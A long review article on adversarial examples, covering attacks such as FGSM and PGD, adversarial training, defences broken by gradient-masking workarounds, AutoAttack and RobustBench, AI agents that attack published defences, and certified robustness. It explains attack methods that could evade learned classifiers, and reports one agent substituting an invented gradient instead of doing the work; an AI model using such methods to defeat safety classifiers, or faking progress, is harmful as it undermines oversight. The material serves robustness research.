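# Adversarial examples and whether functions found by gradient descent must break under strong optimisation

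## 2013 to 2015: what adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, on which a trained model gives a wrong answer although the input looks ordinary to a person. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph overlaid with a pattern too faint for the eye to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Since 2013 researchers have produced such inputs for models that classify images, speech, video, text and malicious software. These cases raise the general question of whether a function found by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, always has inputs that a strong enough search can exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued since 2018 that it does, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. The answer matters wherever a learned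 score is subject to strong search, whether by an attacker, an opponent in a game or another model in training.

### Functions, gradients and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class. For an image, the input x is the list of pixel values. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and researchers read the largest as the model's confidence. Training sets the function's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The loss, J, measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the weights points in the direction of fastest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times on examples from the training distribution, the process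 that supplied the training data.

An attack uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The attacker then changes the input in steps that increase the loss, each making the model a little more wrong about that input. Software that can train a network can therefore also attack it, using a similar amount of computation per step.

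An attack would be trivial if the attacker could change the input without limit, for example by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Most work therefore sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and measures the change by one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Changing every value in an image of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1. Changing only one value, by 1, gives the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size of 1, which is a hundred times larger.

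The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box access is the natural test of whether exploitable inputs exist at all. Black-box attacks are also practical, because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The successor draft that NIST (2026) released in November still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, though it now focuses on AI agents.

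Experimenters allow only small perturbations more for convenience than because real attackers face such a limit. A small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, so any change in the output counts as an error and nobody has to inspect the images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real security seldom depends on this limit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or adding a border, which viewers will tolerate. NIST describes a case in which people got past a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking and blurring their images, without any optimisation.

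Gilmer's group also pointed out that the problem isn't limited to machine learning, since a hand-written classifier or a person can fail in the same way. They treat adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it.

The evidence on the general question comes from three kinds of search. The first starts from a real input and looks for a small change that makes the model err. The second looks through all possible inputs for one with a very high score. The third trains a second system, such as a game-playing opponent or a text generator, to do well by the first system's score. This produces a way of behaving that works across many situations, whereas the other two searches produce single odd inputs. A result about one kind of search does not settle the others, because a model could withstand small changes and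 still give absurd scores to inputs far from any real one. Researchers measure optimisation pressure, the strength of a search, in steps, samples, computing power or the distance that the outputs have drifted from where they began.

### From spam filters to ostriches

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep networks dominated the field. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the start of this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. NIST lists an earlier example, by Kearns and Li, from 1988. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to search for changes that would fool a classifier.

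Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), a paper that dates from 2013. These detectors compute a number g(x) for each file and call the file harmless when g(x) is negative. The attack alters a malicious file step by step, following the gradient of g downwards. If a step takes the file further from the original than a set limit, the attack moves it back to that limit.

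An attacker can easily insert new objects into a PDF file but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the attack could only increase the features, which were counts of about 100 keywords. Linear detectors almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who could not see the detector did nearly as well by using a copy trained on just 100 files, labelled by querying the original.

Neural networks looked much safer in this test because the attack stopped after a few steps. Far from the boundary between the classes, their output was almost flat, so the gradient gave no direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded. A model can therefore seem robust to an attack simply because the attack is weak. They also suggested that the gaps exist because training reduces error on the data, and where data are scarce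 almost nothing constrains the value of g.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes a network give the altered image x + r a chosen wrong label l, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. They searched over c, which sets how much the size of the change counts relative to the loss.

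They succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading classifier of photographs at the time, the average change over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. In the published examples, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, since random noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

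Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised by transfer, the tendency of an example made for one network to fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested the examples made for one network on the others. With changes of 0.06 per pixel, the examples produced error rates of 5 to 8% on networks from the other half, against 2 to 3% for random noise of the same size. With changes of 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50%, while those for noise were still below 3%. Networks from different halves shared a task, a source of data and a training method but no training images, so the accidents of one sample or one training run cannot be the whole cause of transfer.

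The group had no firm explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set never contains one, and yet lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The product of the eight bounds is close to 800,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples but does not prove that any exist.

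*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014, suggests a simpler explanation. Training images are far apart, so a network can do well on them however its function behaves over small distances. On this view, the network does what its designers trained it to do. The argument resembles the PDF study's point about scarce data, and neither yet explains transfer.

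### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the cause was that deep networks are too linear. Most people had guessed that the networks' extreme non-linearity was to blame.

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 10,000 inputs and weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.01 raises the score most by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. Each shift then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 1. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each shift at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The two changes to the input have the same size in either norm, but the first moves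 the score a hundred times as far.

For n inputs, the worst-case shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, and the typical random shift is about εm√n. Their ratio is √n, which is about 1.7 for three inputs but close to 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 inputs.

For a neural network the gradient takes the place of the weights, which leads to the fast gradient sign method:

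x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input value by ε in that direction. If the network were exactly linear near x, this would be the best possible attack that changes no value by more than ε. This is true of logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong when attacked with ε = 0.25. Changes of that size leave visible grey smudges, but people can still read the digits easily. At the same ε, a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Much smaller changes could work on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image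 file can record.

The linear account can also explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. If an attack needs only a direction that agrees broadly with the gradient, adversarial examples occupy wide regions rather than small pockets, and models that learn similar weights for the same task will be vulnerable in similar directions. Goodfellow's group checked this by giving examples made for the maxout network to two simpler models. Where both models erred, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. Even this network, the least linear of the three, agreed far more often than the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits, and the researchers granted that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.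 Averaging several models gave little protection, and an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still erred on 91.1% of the examples aimed at it.

*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reported less transfer between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than earlier studies had found on MNIST. Both the data and the size of the changes may have contributed, since the study used the smallest changes that would fool the original network, and such changes had also transferred weakly in 2013.

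### Fooling images

In the same month, December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) dropped the requirement that the input resemble anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they produced images with an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients. It mutates an image at random, shows it to the network, and keeps it if it raises the score for some class. One version mutated individual pixels, and another mutated a small program that draws regular patterns. Against an MNIST network, every run reached 99.99% confidence for each digit within 50 generations, and the images looked like static or abstract strokes.

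Fooling networks trained on ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of mutating pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. The pattern-drawing version of the search reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Many of the evolved patterns contain features that distinguish their class from the rest, such as a baseball's red stitching on a white background, but not the object itself. AlexNet gave about a fifth of the images evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, compared with the one in a thousand expected by chance.

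A digit classifier must name some digit even when it sees static, so the error is arguably its confidence rather than its label. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how often a maxout network was confident on random noise, without searching for inputs that would fool it. The network gave some digit more than 50% probability in 98.35% of cases. When it had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, and so could reject them all, the figure was still 68%. Inputs far from the data that produce confident predictions are therefore easy to find for these maxout networks, and for many classes finding them takes hardly any optimisation. The RBF network made no such errors.

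Retraining the network on fooling images gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues collected the images, labelled them as a new class, retrained the network, and attacked it again. On MNIST they repeated this 15 times, and the evolutionary search still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that the pattern-drawing program leaves a recognisable style, which is easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 64% of a set of pictures that people had bred with similar software in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the output of one search method, which is a more limited ability than recognising the objects in the original classes.

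Nguyen's group thought discriminative training might be the problem, because it teaches a model to separate classes but not to judge whether an input is likely. A boundary between cats and dogs assigns every point to one side or the other, even points far from any image of either animal. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, might do better. Goodfellow's group reported a counterexample for small changes to real images. A generative model that misclassified only 0.88% of clean MNIST digits misclassified 97.5% under the gradient-sign attack.

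### What linearity does not explain

The linear explanation became the most popular one, but it has two weak points. The first is that its strict form, which assumes a single linear region around each image, is false. A network of the usual kind is exactly linear within small regions of its input space and changes slope at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of these regions, more densely than lines in random directions do. A looser version of the explanation can still hold, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε on an MNIST digit, the class scores changed almost linearly over long ranges of ε.

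The linear argument is also weak because the gap between the classes can grow with the number of inputs, just as the worst-case shift does. If two classes differ by δ on average in each input, in the direction of the weights, their scores differ by δmn. An attack that shifts the score by εmn then carries a typical example over the midpoint only if ε is larger than δ/2. A linear model therefore becomes fragile when training spreads weight over many inputs that each differ only slightly between the classes, and not from high dimension alone. The linear argument does not explain why training would do this. From 2018, researchers tried to explain it in terms of geometry, data and superposition.

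Deep networks don't have to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow's group stressed that, with enough hidden units, a network can represent nearly any function, including one that stays constant around each training image. Ordinary training doesn't specify that property. They suspected that the near-linear units that make networks easy to train also make them easy to perturb. The RBF network's results are consistent with this: it got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. When they tried to build deeper networks with similar behaviour, every one that resisted the attack failed to fit its training data.

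"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tried a more practical defence, mixing attacked images into the training data of a maxout network. The network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The test used the same single-gradient-step attack as the training.

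## 2017 onward: training against attacks and measuring what survives

Training a network on the output of a one-step attack may teach it to resist that attack and little else. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017) trained networks on examples made with the fast gradient sign method. When the permitted changes to each image were large, the networks learned the narrow set of images this method produces and had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. The group proposed that a defender first define the set of changes the network must withstand, then train against the strongest attack within that set. Their version of adversarial training is still the usual defence, and their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is still the usual first test.

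### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on average over the data. Mądry's group replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the expression were close to zero, hardly any image would have an allowed change that could make the network misclassify it, whatever search method the attacker used.

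Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so the group approximated it with PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection, Π, moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so the allowed values run from 92 to 108. With steps of 2 and a random start at 105, two upward steps take the pixel to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient at the new image has the opposite sign, the next step takes the pixel down to 106. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it can't make this kind of correction.

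For each batch of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the training program holds the current weights fixed and runs seven PGD steps on every image. It then makes one ordinary gradient-descent update to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions, because the gradient at the exact worst-case input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The usual neural networks aren't smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

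An attack step takes about as much computation as a training step, so using seven attack steps for each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. On MNIST, Mądry's group used 40 attack steps, which makes the factor about 41. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the factor is higher still if the defence also requires a larger network. Mądry's group found that a larger network was needed. Their smallest networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every input.

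PGD is a local search, so it might not come close to the worst case. To check, the group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist those attacks too.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 93.2% under a 40-step attack. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts reduced its accuracy to 89.3%.

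CIFAR-10 was much harder, even though the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Mądry's group called this result "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and released its models for others to attack.

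### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so it may miss one that would fool the model. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one. A better attack can only lower that limit, and a model that scores 60% in one test could have a true robust accuracy of zero.

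Measuring robustness exactly is infeasible in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is always fast. Mathematical proofs can give a lower limit on robustness, but for most networks that limit is far too low to be informative.

One successful attack therefore proves that an exploitable input exists, while any number of failed attacks cannot prove that none does. This matters even to people who aren't worried about a particular attacker, since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, lists worst-case behaviour as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

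### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails when the gradient is useless, even if adversarial examples are plentiful. This had already happened in the 2013 PDF study, with neural networks whose output was almost flat. In 2018 it turned out to explain why most of the best new defences had seemed to work.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and the seventh partially, reducing it to 55%, while staying within the attack limits the defenders had chosen.

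A defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if an attacker changes a pixel from 103 to 105, the rounded value jumps from 96 to 112. The defence has turned a change of 2 into a change of 16, so it may have made the underlying problem worse. Athalye and colleagues got round such defences by applying the real rounding step when classifying the image, but computing the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong each time, but good enough for the attack to succeed over many steps.

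Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. A third group of defences passes the image through a long loop of computation, such as repeated attempts to clean it up, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it is computed back through the loop. To attack these defences, the researchers rewrote the problem in terms of new variables that let them skip the loop.

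Mądry's adversarial training held up under attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that others had found it difficult to use on ImageNet, and that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

They also listed five signs that a defence is interfering with the search instead of removing the weakness:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
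- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, when it should always succeed.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat this list as a sufficient test, which its authors had never claimed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that a defence can show none of the listed signs and still obscure its gradient.

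The better remedy was the adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. These tests helped less than people had hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from the main conferences, though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. In most cases accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline model.

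The attacks that broke these defences required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had used. Many defenders had tested their defence with an attack built for a different one and had not adapted it. Some had chosen a loss whose maximum need not be a mistake by the model, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. Adding adversarial training to a new defence often made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack leaves the model vulnerable to a strong one.

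One of the thirteen defences, by Xiao and colleagues, deliberately hides the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the input alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is almost useless for finding an attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommended trying gradient-free attacks on defences that are hard to differentiate. They concluded more generally that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

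### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Readers of a new paper have little evidence that its defence works if they must wait for an expert to design an attack against it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed, as a minimum standard, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

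Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few steps, however long the attack continues. A tester who sees no gain from extra steps can't tell from that alone whether the model is robust or the search is stuck. The improved versions start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and resume from the best point found.

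The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A defender can accidentally stop this loss from giving a usable gradient. If a model gives three classes scores of 10, 7 and 5, the softmax gives the top class a probability of about 95%, and the gradient is usable. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the model makes the same decisions, but the top probability is so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero.

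The other version avoids this problem by using a ratio of differences between scores:

−(score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the first class is correct, this gives −3/5, or −0.6, for the scores above, both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time.

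The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the change within the budget that gives the highest loss. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail for different reasons, and their results for three CIFAR-10 models show why. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly, with a budget of about 8/255.

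| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For Mądry's model, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as one would expect if the gradient is informative. Pang's model appears almost invulnerable to one form of PGD but has no robustness against another. On Xiao's model, which keeps only the k largest values, FAB fails on every image the network had classified correctly, and the best attack doesn't use the gradient, which is one of the five warning signs.

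Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models in this way. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST model went from 64.25% to zero. Nearly all of the most robust models used some form of adversarial training. The true robust accuracy can sometimes be bounded closely. For another MNIST model, AutoAttack gave 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%.

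RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have useful gradients, give the same answer each time, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude designs that no standard test can reliably evaluate, including any that really work. AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Xiao's model triggers this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

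In 2021, the top model in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255 came from the paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. It had a standard accuracy of 92.23%, an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.58% and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the model classifies 9,223 correctly when they are unmodified. AutoAttack causes errors on 2,565 of those, leaving 6,658 correct. The paper's own evaluation, which added another attack, caused two more errors.

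The model's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 66.56%, and nobody knows how much lower it is. A cross in the next column means that the warning was not triggered. A tick means that the developers trained the model on extra data. This gives a clear advantage, so a fair comparison is with other models trained on extra data. The line does not measure robustness to larger changes, rotations or stickers. The RobustBench website treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, which is why "best known" has its own column.

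Mądry's old model may be the most informative entry on what strong search can do. Researchers have attacked it for years because it was public and famous. By 2021, the best attack on it beat the second best by only 0.03 points, and the second best beat the third by 0.04. More search of the known kinds had almost stopped finding new failures within that budget. This gives some support to the conjecture that PGD comes close to the worst case, at least for models trained against it. The model still misclassified more than half of all test images under attack.

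Robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. RobustBench lists only robust models, which makes this loss hard to see. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinarily trained models for comparison. The newest robust models come closer to their accuracy than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten.

### AI agents as attackers

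Adaptive attacks need skilled people, and there are far more published defences than people willing to break them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do the work. They started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code, and got the defences from 46 papers running, which gave them 51 real implementations. Most of the others failed because of ordinary technical problems such as outdated software libraries. The researchers added 24 simplified implementations from a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

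General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that gets the defence running in a standard form, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends that to a full PGD attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences but 75% of the simplified ones. The difference suggests that agents could attack a defence in principle but had trouble with untidy research code.

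The results for each stage only partly support that reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences into the standard form, obtained gradients for 22, made the single step work on 13 and completed an attack on 11. So half of its 40 failures came before any attack began. Most of the rest involved missing or useless gradients, the same problem that had misled human researchers in 2018. In one case the agent replaced a troublesome step with an invented gradient that summed the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

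A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported higher scores. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of the real ones and 87% of the simplified ones. AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since these 2025 models, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do. Some of the benchmark's implementations may use poor settings, so breaking one doesn't prove that the published method is worthless.

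AI agents have since begun to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini*, a 2026 conference paper, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent develop new attack algorithms that outperformed the existing ones in their tests. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed recipe would have broken all thirteen defences, but an agent can read a defence's code and revise its attack. If such agents keep improving, a defence's reported robustness will depend less on whether an expert happened to take an interest in it.

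### What a robustness score leaves out

A single accuracy figure leaves out what happens during the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examines whether the path of a PGD attack carries useful information about the model. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, in three ways: normally, against PGD with a budget of 0.1, and against PGD with a budget of 0.2. Durgule then recorded the loss, the gradient direction and the first wrong answer over 20 attack steps, for 3,000 images per model.

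The normally trained network misclassified all 10,000 test images under attack, typically at the first step. The other two networks had very similar loss curves, which ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but at a budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that a smooth, slowly rising loss is not a reliable sign of robustness and that the step at which the model first fails is a better sign.

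The comparison is weaker than it looks because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar curves. The study shows more convincingly that adversarial training protected the first model against the changes it was trained on but left little margin beyond them. Doubling the budget cut the model's robust accuracy from 73% to 8%, a drop that could not be predicted from its score at the smaller budget alone. The experiment covers one small architecture and one simple data set, but the drop is consistent with what others have found at larger scale.

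*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that adversarial training as a whole still withstands attacks in tests, but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. The paper found no defence that is robust in practice, provably robust and able to scale.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues think the field's prospects have got worse. They made this case in *Position* (2025), and the argument later appeared at ICML 2026. With image classifiers, researchers had a clear definition of error, an agreed limit on the attacker's changes and a gradient to follow, yet after a decade that problem is still largely unsolved. They argue that researchers studying language models can't state precisely what counts as a harmful answer, have no natural limit on the attacker's inputs, and often can't reproduce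 one another's tests.

Rando and colleagues also consider two objections to their position. The first is that small changes to images were always a stand-in for real security, so the new problems may seem harder only because they are the real ones. The second is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case and doubt that current tests could detect much progress. They want researchers who study robustness as a scientific question to return to small, formally defined problems, where they can at least tell when a defence has failed.

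## 2017 onward: proving that no adversarial example exists within a limit

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. Since 2017 researchers have built programs that attempt such proofs, one input at a time. If a program proves this for every change up to some distance, that distance is a certified radius for the input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius at least as large as the largest allowed change.

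Given enough time, exact methods always either prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit or find one. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and is safe as long as f stays above 0.7. ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs x₁ and x₂ both start at 0.5, and an attacker may move each by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

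Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU returns something between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on f is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is below 0.7, so the method fails to certify the function.

No allowed input gives 0.6. A sum of 0.8 requires x₁ to be 0.4, but a ReLU output of 0.2 requires x₁ to be 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. In a deep network this error tends to grow from layer to layer.

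Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing the ReLU with that line gives f ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1, which is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.7. This bound is better but still slightly too low, because f has to stay above 0.7.

Splitting on the sign of the ReLU's input gives the true minimum of f. If x₁ is at least x₂, the ReLU returns x₁ − x₂ and f simplifies to 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the ReLU returns zero and f is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. These two cases cover every allowed input, so the minimum is 0.8 and the function is safe.

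### Branch-and-bound

If the inputs to k of a network's ReLUs can change sign within the perturbation limit, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs to check. Early exact methods passed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, for example as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. As of 2019, these methods had not handled networks with more than about 100,000 units.

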